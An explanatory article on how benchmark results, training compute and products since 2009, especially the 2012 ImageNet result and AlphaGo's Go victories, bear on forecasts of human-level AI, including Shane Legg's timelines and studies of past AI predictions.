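# How measured AI progress since 2009 changed forecasts of advanced AI

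## What AI could do in 2009, and what was expected of it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do work people do by thinking, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or planning a route. Since the 1950s, some AI researchers have tried to predict when a machine would match people across most cognitive tasks, a level now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI differ, so a predicted date means little unless the forecaster says which definition it uses. For decades, forecasters relied almost entirely on opinion. After 2009, measurements of AI progress accumulated, and many researchers changed their forecasts and, with them, their sense of how urgent the risks were.

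### Benchmarks, compute and products

The measurements fall into benchmark results, training compute and deployment.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Because the tasks stay the same, researchers can compare scores from different years to measure progress. But a score can't show whether the skill extends beyond the test. Chess is the standard example. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the history of AI forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, writes that some of the first AI researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding human thought. In 1997, a machine that could only play chess beat the world champion.

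Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Researchers can count it for any model, so they can plot a digit reader and a translation program on the same chart, and its growth after 2009 gave forecasters a trend to extend. But a badly designed program can use any amount of compute and learn nothing, so a forecaster who starts from compute has to add a claim about how much ability a given amount produces. Disagreements are usually about that claim.

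Deployment means products in use. A firm that pays for a system year after year has tested it on messy cases with money at stake, which few benchmarks do. But a useful system may not be general. In the 1980s Digital Equipment Corporation ran an "expert system", a program built to reproduce a specialist's decisions, called R1, which could only configure customers' computer orders. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes. The lack of a product is also weak evidence that AI can't do a task, since cost, law and liability keep some working systems off the market.

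### The field in 2009

Neural networks, the method behind nearly all the progress that followed, were then out of favour. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Training on examples adjusts the strengths of the connections, which are called parameters. When the ACM, the computing profession's main society, gave Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio its 2018 Turing Award, it wrote that by the early 2000s they were among "a small group" still committed to the approach. Psychologists had kept some faith in it, but Hinton recalled in the University of Toronto's *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton* that computer scientists had become "thoroughly disenchanted".

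Slow training was part of the trouble. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, counted the parameters in recent networks of one popular type, the deep belief network, and found between 1.6 and 3.8 million. They wanted to train one with 100 million, which would have taken several weeks on an ordinary processor. They moved the work to a graphics card, a chip made for video games that has hundreds of small cores working at once. Moving data on and off the card took far longer than the arithmetic. When they multiplied two large matrices, the computation took only 0.5% of the total time. They therefore kept all the parameters on the card and sent the training examples over in large batches. Training ran up to 70 times faster than on an ordinary processor, and their four-layer network with 100 million parameters took about a day.

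Speech recognisers and translation programs were already in public use in 2009, but they made frequent mistakes. Both relied mainly on statistics about which sounds and words tend to go together. Raina and colleagues wanted larger neural networks partly because of results in language technology. They pointed out that in spelling correction and language modelling (estimating which words are likely to come next), simple old models could beat newer, cleverer ones just because engineers could train the simple ones on orders of magnitude more text. They suspected that neural networks might also improve a good deal if they were bigger.

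*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) released 3.2 million labelled photographs in 5,247 categories, about 100 times as many images as in the small collections most vision researchers had used to train and test their programs. Deng and colleagues took the category names from WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a tree, and entered them into image search engines. Only about 10% of the results were correct, so they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to vote on each picture, with more votes for hard categories ("Burmese cat") than for easy ones ("cat"). An independent check found 99.7% of the sampled labels correct. Deng and colleagues planned to reach about 50 million images within two years. In their own recognition trials, their programs identified a picture by finding the most similar stored ones, without using a neural network. Neural networks could already read handwritten digits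 well, but whether networks of that type could sort ordinary photographs was still largely an open question.

### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leaders in the field to consider the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng of the graphics-card paper. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA.

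Biologists in 1975 had faced sudden, fast-moving developments, wrote the panel's two chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, whereas AI scientists openly called their own field's pace "somewhat disappointing". The panel was on the whole sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers begin to design computers more intelligent than themselves, and equally sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. One subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Still, the panelists wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a proper definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could study its likelihood. The panel took misuse more seriously, and thought it wise to prepare, before any case appeared, for malicious software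 that learns and reasons.

The interim report attaches no probabilities or dates to these doubts, so nobody can score it as a forecast, but it is good evidence of the mood at the time. Bart Selman, the other chair, later recalled in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action". Within five years, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. A survey at the 2009 conference on AGI, whose research community was much smaller than AI's as a whole, found far more optimism than the panel had shown.

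### How to read a timeline

Shane Legg was one of the optimists. He was then a researcher at University College London and would soon co-found the AI company DeepMind. His December 2009 forecast is unusually precise, which makes it a good example to learn from.

In AI forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. The mean is the average of all the years, each weighted by its probability. A 90% range is a span of years that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of including the arrival date.

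Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, put his mode for "roughly human level AGI" at about 2025, his mean at 2028 and his 90% range at 2018 to 2036. He had been saying 2025 for ten years. He explained that the mean was later because he had tried this time to quantify his beliefs more systematically, not because he had become more pessimistic. The probability he gave to the 2030s pulled the average up.

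That is normal for this sort of question. AI cannot arrive in the past, but it can arrive very late, so the counters bunch on the near side and trail off on the far side. Legg's range runs seven years below his mode and eleven above it. Late counters leave the mode where it is, push the median a little and drag the mean the most. At the end of 2011 he kept the forecast unchanged and described it as log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve. For a log-normal waiting time with parameters μ and σ:

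- mode = e^(μ − σ²)
- median = e^μ
- mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

In a lognormal distribution, the mode comes first, then the median, then the mean. Counted from the end of 2011, Legg's mode was 13 years away and his mean 16, which gives σ ≈ 0.37 and a median just under 15 years away, or about 2027. The choice among the three matters little here, but it matters a lot when the distribution has a longer tail. A forecast that gives even a 1% chance to "never" has a median date but no mean date.

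Legg also seems to have been least settled about the tail. When the interviewer Alexander Kruel asked him, around the same time, for the years by which he gave human-level AI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, he answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. That answer left 10% for the years after 2050, while the log-normal curve leaves less than 1%.

Legg extended a fifty-year graph of the fastest supercomputers' speeds and expected them to reach about 10^18 operations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. (These figures are machine speeds, not training compute.) He concluded that computer power would probably no longer be the obstacle and that the open question was whether anyone would find the right algorithms. He looked to neuroscience for those algorithms. Researchers had found that the brain learns from reward much as some existing programs did. He called the cortex "the really tough nut to crack" and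 guessed that within ten years deep belief networks or something like them would do its job in a machine.

Carl Shulman objected in the comments that the range was too narrow. He argued that people with comparable knowledge of AI and neuroscience gave widely different dates, so anyone who put 90% on an 18-year window should explain why the others were wrong. He named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as someone who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both fields gave estimates like his, but admitted that this was quite likely a selection effect. Shulman's argument was stronger, and Legg partly conceded it when he gave Kruel the date 2050.

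Legg's central date has barely moved since 2009. He now gives a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He defines this as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which would also be capable of exceptional feats such as producing a new scientific theory, three to six years later. In the test he has in mind, a system must pass a broad suite of typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it must search for months without finding a weak point. This standard is much more definite than the "roughly human level" of 2009 and perhaps easier to reach, so the two forecasts may not be about quite the same thing. As of 2026, the year he originally considered most likely has passed, and ten years of his original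 range remain.

### Why many people distrusted such dates

AI researchers had made overoptimistic forecasts before. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosive development in science in about 1978, and by 1970 he had moved a similar forecast to 1994, give or take ten years. Such disappointments contributed to the "AI winters", periods when funders and the public lost interest. The first began around 1973, when a critical report by James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. Another followed the 1980s boom in expert systems.

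Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, turned the suspicion into statistics. From a database of 257 predictions about AI they took the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI and reduced each to a single year. Gaps of fifty years between experts were common. There was also a bulge at 16 to 25 years ahead, close enough to make the predictor's work sound relevant and far enough off that nobody would check it during his career. Of 62 expert predictions 21 fell there, as did 13 of 33 by non-experts, and 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. (A rival theory, that experts place AI at the end of their own lives, did badly: only 12 of 55 predictions came within five years of it.)

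Armstrong and Sotala argued that AGI forecasts were poor because experts get good at tasks where they quickly learn whether they were right, and AGI forecasters had never had that feedback. They also distinguished "grind", steady work whose pace managers can estimate fairly well, from insight, whose timing is hard to predict. Faster computers come from grind, so a forecast that goes from faster computers to AI works only if no new insight is needed. Legg himself argued that the algorithms were still missing.

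The paper's headline finding that experts and non-experts make similar predictions was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that it came from a misread spreadsheet. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had used to identify experts seems to have recorded how each prediction was justified, and some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a piece with the same title, confirmed the mistake and attributed it to a misunderstanding about the coding. When Armstrong re-sorted the sparse data by profession, 54% of the predictions by AGI researchers lay 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. AGI researchers are therefore among the optimists, as one would expect if the people who choose to work on AGI are those who think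 it is near.

Legg has kept the same forecast date as the years have passed, unlike the forecasters in the joke that AI is always twenty years away. His forecast was open to the same suspicion when he made it, because its mode was 16 years away and its mean was 19 years away.

Muehlhauser checked the original sources and concluded that the over-hype was real but that people exaggerate it. He dates its peak to 1956–1973. Simon's best-known prediction, from 1960, was that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do", though in the same passage he expected people to keep the advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article is unreliable; for example, it calls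 Alan Turing "Ronald". In 1972, still within that period, the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American colleagues. The most common answer, given by 42%, was that adult human-level computing systems were more than 50 years away, which meant after 2022. Another 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 27% within 20 years.

Muehlhauser thinks the AI boom of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems that could make money, and had little to do with human-level AI. The collection of past forecasts contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. He also noted that about 70% of the collected forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or the people Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012, including Legg. A sample drawn from so few groups is poor evidence that AI forecasters are always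 too early, or that any of them were good at forecasting.

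## Image recognition: the 2012 ImageNet result

In 2009 it was still unclear whether neural networks could sort ordinary photographs. The October 2012 results of a yearly contest on the ImageNet collection showed clearly that they could, and within a year or two most computer vision researchers had switched to neural networks.

### The contest

Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, started the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge in 2010. Each team trained its program on the same set of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, sorted into 1,000 categories. The program then labelled test photographs whose correct labels the organisers kept secret. It could name five categories for each photograph, and the organisers counted an error only if the official label was not among them. This measure, called top-5 error, allows five guesses because a photograph of a desk, for example,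 may show a lamp, a mug and a keyboard but has only one official label.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the results up to 2014, and *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the later ones. The table covers programs trained on the supplied pictures.

| Entry | Top-5 error | Method |
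|---|---|---|
| 2010 winner | 28.2% | hand-designed features |
| 2011 winner | 25.8% | hand-designed features |
| 2012 winner (AlexNet) | 16.4% | deep neural network |
| 2012 runner-up (University of Tokyo) | 26.2% | hand-designed features |
| 2013 winner | 11.7% | deep neural network |
| 2014 winner | 6.7% | deep neural network |
| 2015 winner | 3.6% | deep neural network |
| 2016 winner | 3.0% | deep neural network |
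| 2017 winner | 2.3% | deep neural network |
| Trained person (2014 estimate) | 5.1% | |

The human error rate of 5.1% comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test photograph beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 sample pictures for each. Their first annotator, who set the 5.1% figure, practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 more at about one a minute. A second annotator practised on only 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Nearly half of those errors came from overlooking the right category in the list. Andrej Karpathy, a co-author, writes that people jokingly call him the "reference human" for ImageNet, and that he had to learn a lot about dog breeds to do the work.

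The annotator's 5.1% error rate, measured on 1,500 photographs, has a margin of about 1.1 percentage points either way, which doesn't account for how typical the annotator was. People without training do much worse. AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the pace of AI, had five people try the test for *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). Their median error was 19%. This figure is rough because it comes from a few friends with no time limit, but by that standard the 2012 winner already made fewer errors than the ordinary person.

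### How AlexNet worked

Earlier winners worked in two stages. Programmers wrote formulas that summarised small patches of a photograph, such as by the direction of their edges or their mix of colours, and the program pooled the summaries into a long list of numbers. A fairly simple classifier then learned which lists went with which category. Only the classifier learned from the labels, so the result depended heavily on what the programmers had chosen to measure.

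Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto replaced both stages with one network that learned from the raw pixels. They entered it as "SuperVision", and it later became known as AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes a network of eight layers with 60 million parameters. The first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels. The program slides every filter across the picture in steps of four pixels and records how strongly each spot matches. This kind of network is called convolutional, and it needs far fewer parameters than one that connects every unit to every pixel because it uses each filter across the whole picture.

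The program learned its filters during training rather than having them written by hand. It compared its answer with the label, worked backwards through the layers to find how each parameter had contributed to the error, and adjusted each one slightly. The first layer's filters came to respond to edges at various angles and to blobs of colour. Each of the next four convolutional layers picked out patterns in the previous layer's output, and three final layers turned these into a probability for each category. Depth mattered, because accuracy on the first guess fell by about two percentage points when Krizhevsky and colleagues removed any one of the middle layers.

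AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design LeCun had used to read handwriting two decades earlier. His 1998 document reader had seven layers but only 60,000 parameters, a thousandth as many as AlexNet. A network as large as AlexNet was slower to train and more likely to overfit.

To speed up training, the Toronto group used two consumer graphics cards, Nvidia's GTX 580. Each had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so they put half on each card and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. They also computed each unit's output from its input x as max(0, x), instead of using the usual S-shaped curves, which flatten out at the ends and slow learning. In a test, a smaller network using max(0, x) reached the same training error six times faster than one using an S-shaped curve. Training the full network took five to six days, for about 90 passes through the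 1.2 million pictures.

Overfitting means that a network memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones. The network had 60 million parameters, and even 1.2 million photographs were too few to prevent overfitting. Krizhevsky and colleagues therefore trained it on randomly shifted crops and mirror images of each photograph, and varied the colours, since a change in lighting doesn't change what an object is. They also used a recent technique called dropout, which switched off a random half of the units in two of the last layers at each training step, so that no unit could depend on particular other units. At test time all the units were active, with their outputs halved. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, but without it the network overfitted substantially.

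### Why the lead mattered

The winning program's lead was impressive, though its absolute accuracy was not. With five guesses at each photograph, it still got one in six wrong, but it finished almost ten percentage points ahead of the runner-up. According to ImageNet's official results, the next three teams had error rates between 26.2% and 27.1%, all using hand-designed features. The runner-up had not even matched the 2011 winner's 25.8%, though the organisers had changed some of the categories in between. Good laboratories had been refining the same approach and getting similar results, while the winner was a first entry built on a different approach.

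The abstract of the Toronto paper gives an even larger gap in error rates, 15.3% against 26.2%, but the lower figure includes two networks first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million pictures. The comparable figure without this extra training data is 16.4%, an average over five networks. A single network scored 18.2% and would still have won easily. In ImageNet's analysis of the 2012 entries, AlexNet was ahead of the runner-up in nearly all categories.

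How far ahead of schedule was it? AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the jump in years of earlier progress. The winning error had fallen from 28.2% to 25.8% between 2010 and 2011, and one can take that as the normal yearly step. The answer depends on the scale:

- On the raw error, the fall from 25.8% to 16.4% equals 3.9 normal steps. One year had passed, so the result came about 3 years early.
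- On the logarithm of the error, it equals 5.1 steps, or about 4 years early.
- On 1 divided by the error, it equals 6.7 steps, or about 6 years early.

AI Impacts prefers the second and third scales, because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is surely easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. The jump falls short of ten years of progress, AI Impacts' threshold for a large discontinuity, on all three scales. But the earlier trend is based on a single step between two contests whose categories differed by about a third, and AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve ambiguous. The jump was plainly large, but two data points aren't enough to determine whether it was worth three years of progress or six.

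### What followed

Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence in October 2012. The audience was impressed but argued about whether the method would also find objects within a scene and whether other groups could make it work.

In 2013, 24 teams entered the ImageNet contest, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. By 2014 almost all did. The contest also had a detection task, in which a program must find and outline every object from a list of 200 kinds. It is scored by mean average precision, which is higher when a program finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. The winning score rose from 22.6% in 2013 to 43.9% in 2014. Training sets had also grown, but when Russakovsky and colleagues retrained some of the same programs on the larger sets, each addition of data raised the score by only about one to four points,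 so most of the gain between 2013 and 2014 came from better methods. By 2017 the winning score was 73%.

Speech recognition had provided evidence that large networks on graphics chips worked on real data three years before the ImageNet result, although the usual story puts ImageNet first. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* relates that Hinton's group trained a network to recognise speech on Nvidia's chips in 2009, and that he was surprised by how well it worked. He told an audience of about a thousand researchers to buy the cards, then asked Nvidia for a free one, and Nvidia refused. Vision researchers still wanted to see results on their own datasets.

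Companies moved quickly. Hinton and his two students formed a company with the aim of selling it, and Google bought it within months for $44 million. In an epilogue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, they list Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu among the many firms that had put deep networks to wide use. That is stronger evidence than the contest score, because these firms were running the networks in their own products. (The training compute needed to match AlexNet also fell, which made such use cheaper.)

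### Who changed their minds, and about what

In a prologue to the same reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that most vision researchers had assumed nobody would ever solve the classification of natural images just by showing labelled examples to a neural network. The leading vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators, they write, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. After the small improvement of 2011, Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too hard for most algorithms, according to Understanding AI. She and most of her colleagues thought of the neural network as "a dusty artifact", and her first reaction to the 2012 score was disbelief. LeCun, who had spent decades defending an unpopular approach, stood up in Florence and called the result "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision".

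The optimists of 2009, such as Raina and colleagues and Legg, did not predict an error rate for the contest, so nobody can score their hopes for neural networks as forecasts. But they better anticipated what more data and computation would do.

After 2012, predictions became more specific. The Toronto paper predicted that its results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics chips] and bigger datasets". The error fell by more than three quarters in three years, but the contest's training set stayed the same from 2012, so bigger datasets can't explain the fall among entries that used only the supplied pictures. Faster chips and new ideas about how to build deeper networks both helped. In September 2014, when their human annotator still beat the best program, Russakovsky and colleagues expected that people would soon win only with considerable effort and expertise. Five months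 later, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error of 4.94%, just under the human 5.1%.

The result changed views about methods and image recognition, but there is much less evidence that it changed anyone's forecast date for human-level AI. Legg's barely changed. Selman recalled a shift in mood, but people can take a risk more seriously without naming a year, and in 2012 few had a stated timeline to revise. The result is also relevant to Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between steady work and insight. A good part of the improvement came from running a known design at a much larger scale, so insight was perhaps less of a bottleneck than the sceptics believed, at least for vision.

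### Did the scores overstate what the programs could see?

In early 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* claimed that a machine had beaten a human at recognising objects, but warned against concluding that machine vision was better in general. The margin of 0.16 points was far smaller than the uncertainty in the human error rate, which came from one annotator. ResNet, the network that won the 2015 contest, had an error rate of 3.6%, which left little reasonable doubt that it had beaten that annotator. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) accordingly credits ResNet with being the first to beat the human result, despite the earlier claim.

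The human and the software made different kinds of mistakes, however. Russakovsky and colleagues examined the roughly 100 photographs out of 1,500 that GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, got wrong. In 22 of them the object was very small or thin, such as a quill. Another 13 had been altered with a photo filter, and 6 showed a toy, a sketch or some other likeness of the object. Their human annotator made no errors because an object was small or drawn. More than a third of the human errors came from fine distinctions, such as those among the test's 120 or so dog breeds, and about a quarter came from not knowing that a category was on the list. If the test had included fewer dogs and more sketches, software would have taken longer to overtake the human.

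The labels were also a problem. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reported that when people annotated the pictures again, some photographs had more than one valid label. In some categories, people often picked a different object from the official one as the main subject. A program can therefore lose points for a sensible answer, or gain them by learning which object ImageNet's labellers tended to choose. Russakovsky and colleagues had estimated that about 0.3% of the labels were wrong, which hardly matters when the winning error is 16% but does when it is 2.3%.

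From 2013, researchers showed that they could alter a photograph so slightly that a person saw no difference, yet a network would label it with high confidence as an unrelated object. These altered pictures, called adversarial examples, suggest that networks may rely on very different cues from those people use. They matter for safety because someone can make them on purpose. Researchers also collected new photographs, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could, and networks did clearly worse on them than on the original test.

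The second finding only partly undermines the test scores. They overstated how reliable the programs were, but the networks that had done best on the old test generally did best on the new one too, so the scores were still a broadly good guide to which programs were better and whether they were improving. The advances in detection also suggest real improvement, since a trick that worked only on the classification test would not have carried over. Adversarial examples are a harder objection to answer, because higher accuracy on ordinary photographs did not eliminate them. Resistance to them, measured on a small image collection called CIFAR-10, later became the subject of a forecasting question.

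The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, when it had little left to measure. *Introduction to Computer Vision*, published in September 2026, treats the contest's purpose as essentially fulfilled.

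## Go: a win expected to take another decade

Few people had made precise forecasts about image recognition before 2012, but programmers had been predicting for years when a computer would beat top players at the board game Go. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in March 2016, anyone could check which forecasts had been wrong and by how much.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Chess programs look ahead through moves and replies, then score the positions they reach, largely by adding up the values of the pieces. Neither step works well in Go. Looking ahead is harder because there are far more possible sequences of moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo, reports about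 250 legal moves per turn in Go, compared with 35 in chess, and about 150 moves per game, compared with 80. Scoring is harder because the value of a stone depends on all the other stones.

### The dates on record

Amateur Go grades run from 30 kyu, the weakest, to 1 kyu, and then up through the dan grades. Professionals have a separate dan scale, from 1 to 9. A difference of one amateur grade is worth roughly one handicap stone, a free move for the weaker player at the start.

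Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. The gains were uneven. In a yearly challenge against teenage trainee professionals, the handicap a program needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and at another point did not change for three years. Roughly half of the progress came from faster hardware. Each doubling of computation raised a program's Elo rating by about 100 points, which gives it about a 65% chance of beating an opponent at its previous rating. This gain shrank as programs got stronger.

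Around 2005, programmers began using random play to judge positions. In Monte Carlo tree search, a program plays many random games to the end from each candidate move and prefers the moves that lead to more wins. *Go-bot, go*, an article by the game researchers Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), describes dramatic early gains followed by a few slower years. The researchers believed that programs would eventually match the human masters, but gave no date.

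Others did:

- In 1997 John Tromp, an academic and amateur player, bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. He won the bet, and in January 2012 lost a rematch to a program called Zen19, as *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) relates.
- In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, a designer of the chess machine Deep Blue, expected a Go machine of world-champion level within ten years, in an article that git.captnemo.in (2018) reproduces. He planned to get there by brute force. Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game* gives his reasoning: within a decade engineers could build a special-purpose computer a million times more powerful than Deep Blue, and better methods of discarding moves would do the rest.
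- In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in program strength and got superhuman play in four years.
- In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had introduced Monte Carlo tree search and wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* "maybe ten years".
- In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, said five years at most.

The last three forecasts come from *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), published the day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. In it, Miles Brundage complains that nobody had polled the experts properly, and that the claim "experts said ten years" rested on a few convenient quotations. He has a point, since Hsu and Bowling were right, Yamashita was a year too early and Coulom was about eight years too late. But Coulom was a leading expert, and people remembered his date.

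### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept the tree search and replaced most of the randomness with judgement that it had learned from games.

DeepMind first trained a 13-layer convolutional network, the same general type as AlexNet, on 30 million positions from human games on KGS, an online Go server. This policy network takes in the board as if it were a picture and outputs a probability for every legal move. On positions outside its training set, it picked the human expert's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

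DeepMind then trained a copy of the network through self-play. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and after each game DeepMind adjusted its parameters to make moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The new network beat the original in more than 80% of their games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, without looking ahead, while Pachi ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

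The third step was a value network, which estimates from a single position who will win. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it overfitted, because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same final result. DeepMind then generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each. With the human games, the network's error had been 0.19 on training positions and 0.37 on new ones. With the self-play games, it was 0.226 and 0.234.

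During a game, the search combines these parts. It runs many simulations, each of which starts from the current position and works down a tree of possible continuations. At every step the simulation takes the move with the highest value of Q + u, where:

- Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through the move
- u is proportional to P / (1 + N), with P the policy network's probability for the move and N the number of times the search has already tried it

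AlphaGo's search initially favors moves that a strong human would probably play, but this preference fades as the search simulates how those moves turn out. At the end of each simulated branch, AlphaGo evaluates the position as (1 − λ)v + λz, where v is the value network's estimate and z is the result of one quick game that a much cruder policy plays to the finish. That policy takes 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. An even mix, λ = 0.5, worked best. After the search, AlphaGo plays the move it tried most often in its simulations.

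Although the self-play network was the stronger player, the network trained only on human games was better at choosing which moves to explore, presumably because people consider a wider range of good moves. Self-play still helped, because the stronger network produced the games from which the value network learned.

### The matches

Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone even when it gave that program four handicap stones.

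AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, on 5–9 October 2015 and won 5–0. No program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap before. DeepMind ran it on 1,202 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 176 graphics chips (GPUs) for the match. Fan Hui won two of five informal games played with less time per move, which Brundage says the press often left out.

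Fan Hui ranked around 600th or 700th in the world, according to CNRS News, and experts thought that a player like Lee Sedol would have beaten the October version comfortably. DeepMind's engineers agreed about that version, but they had kept improving the program. Brundage took DeepMind's tests of how strength varied with the number of GPUs, run at 2 seconds a move, and extrapolated to the equivalent of about 5 minutes a move. Even without counting any improvement in the software, this put AlphaGo at roughly Lee's level, near 3,500 Elo. Brundage gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning, and it beat Lee 4–1.

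In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in a three-game match. Later that year DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play alone and won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke. AlphaGo Zero also became a prominent point on charts of training compute. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates superhuman play to 2017, more than thirty years after programs had passed the level of a human beginner. As of 2026, programs still play better than the best humans.

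### How early was it?

The win came eight years before Coulom's date, but that date was much later than the trend suggested. By mid-2014 Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional with a four-stone handicap. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, which plots public games between people and programs back to 1989, counts an n-stone handicap as n − ½ stones, so Crazy Stone was about three and a half stones weaker than the professional. At a gain of one stone a year, a program would have drawn level around the end of 2017.

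Extrapolating from Zen19's progress leads to a similar date. Zen19 rose from 1-dan on KGS in 2009 to 5-dan in 2012, and computer-go.info's scale puts the best professionals at about amateur 9-dan. At one grade a year, it would have reached that level in 2016. KGS grades were generous, though, and one strong player put Zen19 at about European 3-dan, which would move the date to 2018. A straight-line forecast would therefore have been 2016 to 2018, which makes AlphaGo perhaps two years early and conceivably on time.

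AlphaGo's advance looked more sudden than it was because progress in other Go programs had slowed after 2012. AlphaGo won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone while giving it a four-stone handicap, which implies a lead of more than four stones, or four years of ordinary progress for one program. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* described AlphaGo as "coming out of nowhere", and contrasted it with the ten years of work behind Deep Blue.

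Brundage thought that much of AlphaGo's lead over other programs came from hardware. He could find no rival that ran on more than about 36 CPUs, and the only one he knew to use GPUs was a Facebook program, whose largest version had 64 GPUs and 8 CPUs. In DeepMind's own tests, more hardware alone raised AlphaGo from amateur to professional level, with a rating of about 2,200 on one GPU and well over 3,000 on the largest cluster, which had 280 GPUs. Brundage estimated that with one GPU, AlphaGo would have been only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no better than an experimental version of Zen that briefly reached 7-dan in January 2016, reportedly after its makers added neural networks.

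Subtracting the hardware in this way overstates its role a little. DeepMind gave the programs 5 seconds a move when it compared AlphaGo with its rivals but only 2 seconds when it varied the hardware, so the one-GPU figure makes AlphaGo look weaker than it was. A more serious problem is that Crazy Stone used no GPUs and could not simply have been run on 176 of them. According to computer-go.info, Go programs gained little from faster processors between about 2000 and 2006, until a form of tree search arrived that could use them. Similarly, part of the apparent hardware gain in 2015 came from neural networks that could make use of the chips. The returns from adding hardware were also falling steeply by then. The version that played Fan Hui had more than twenty times as many chips as the single-machine version and won 77% of the games between them, an advantage of about one stone.

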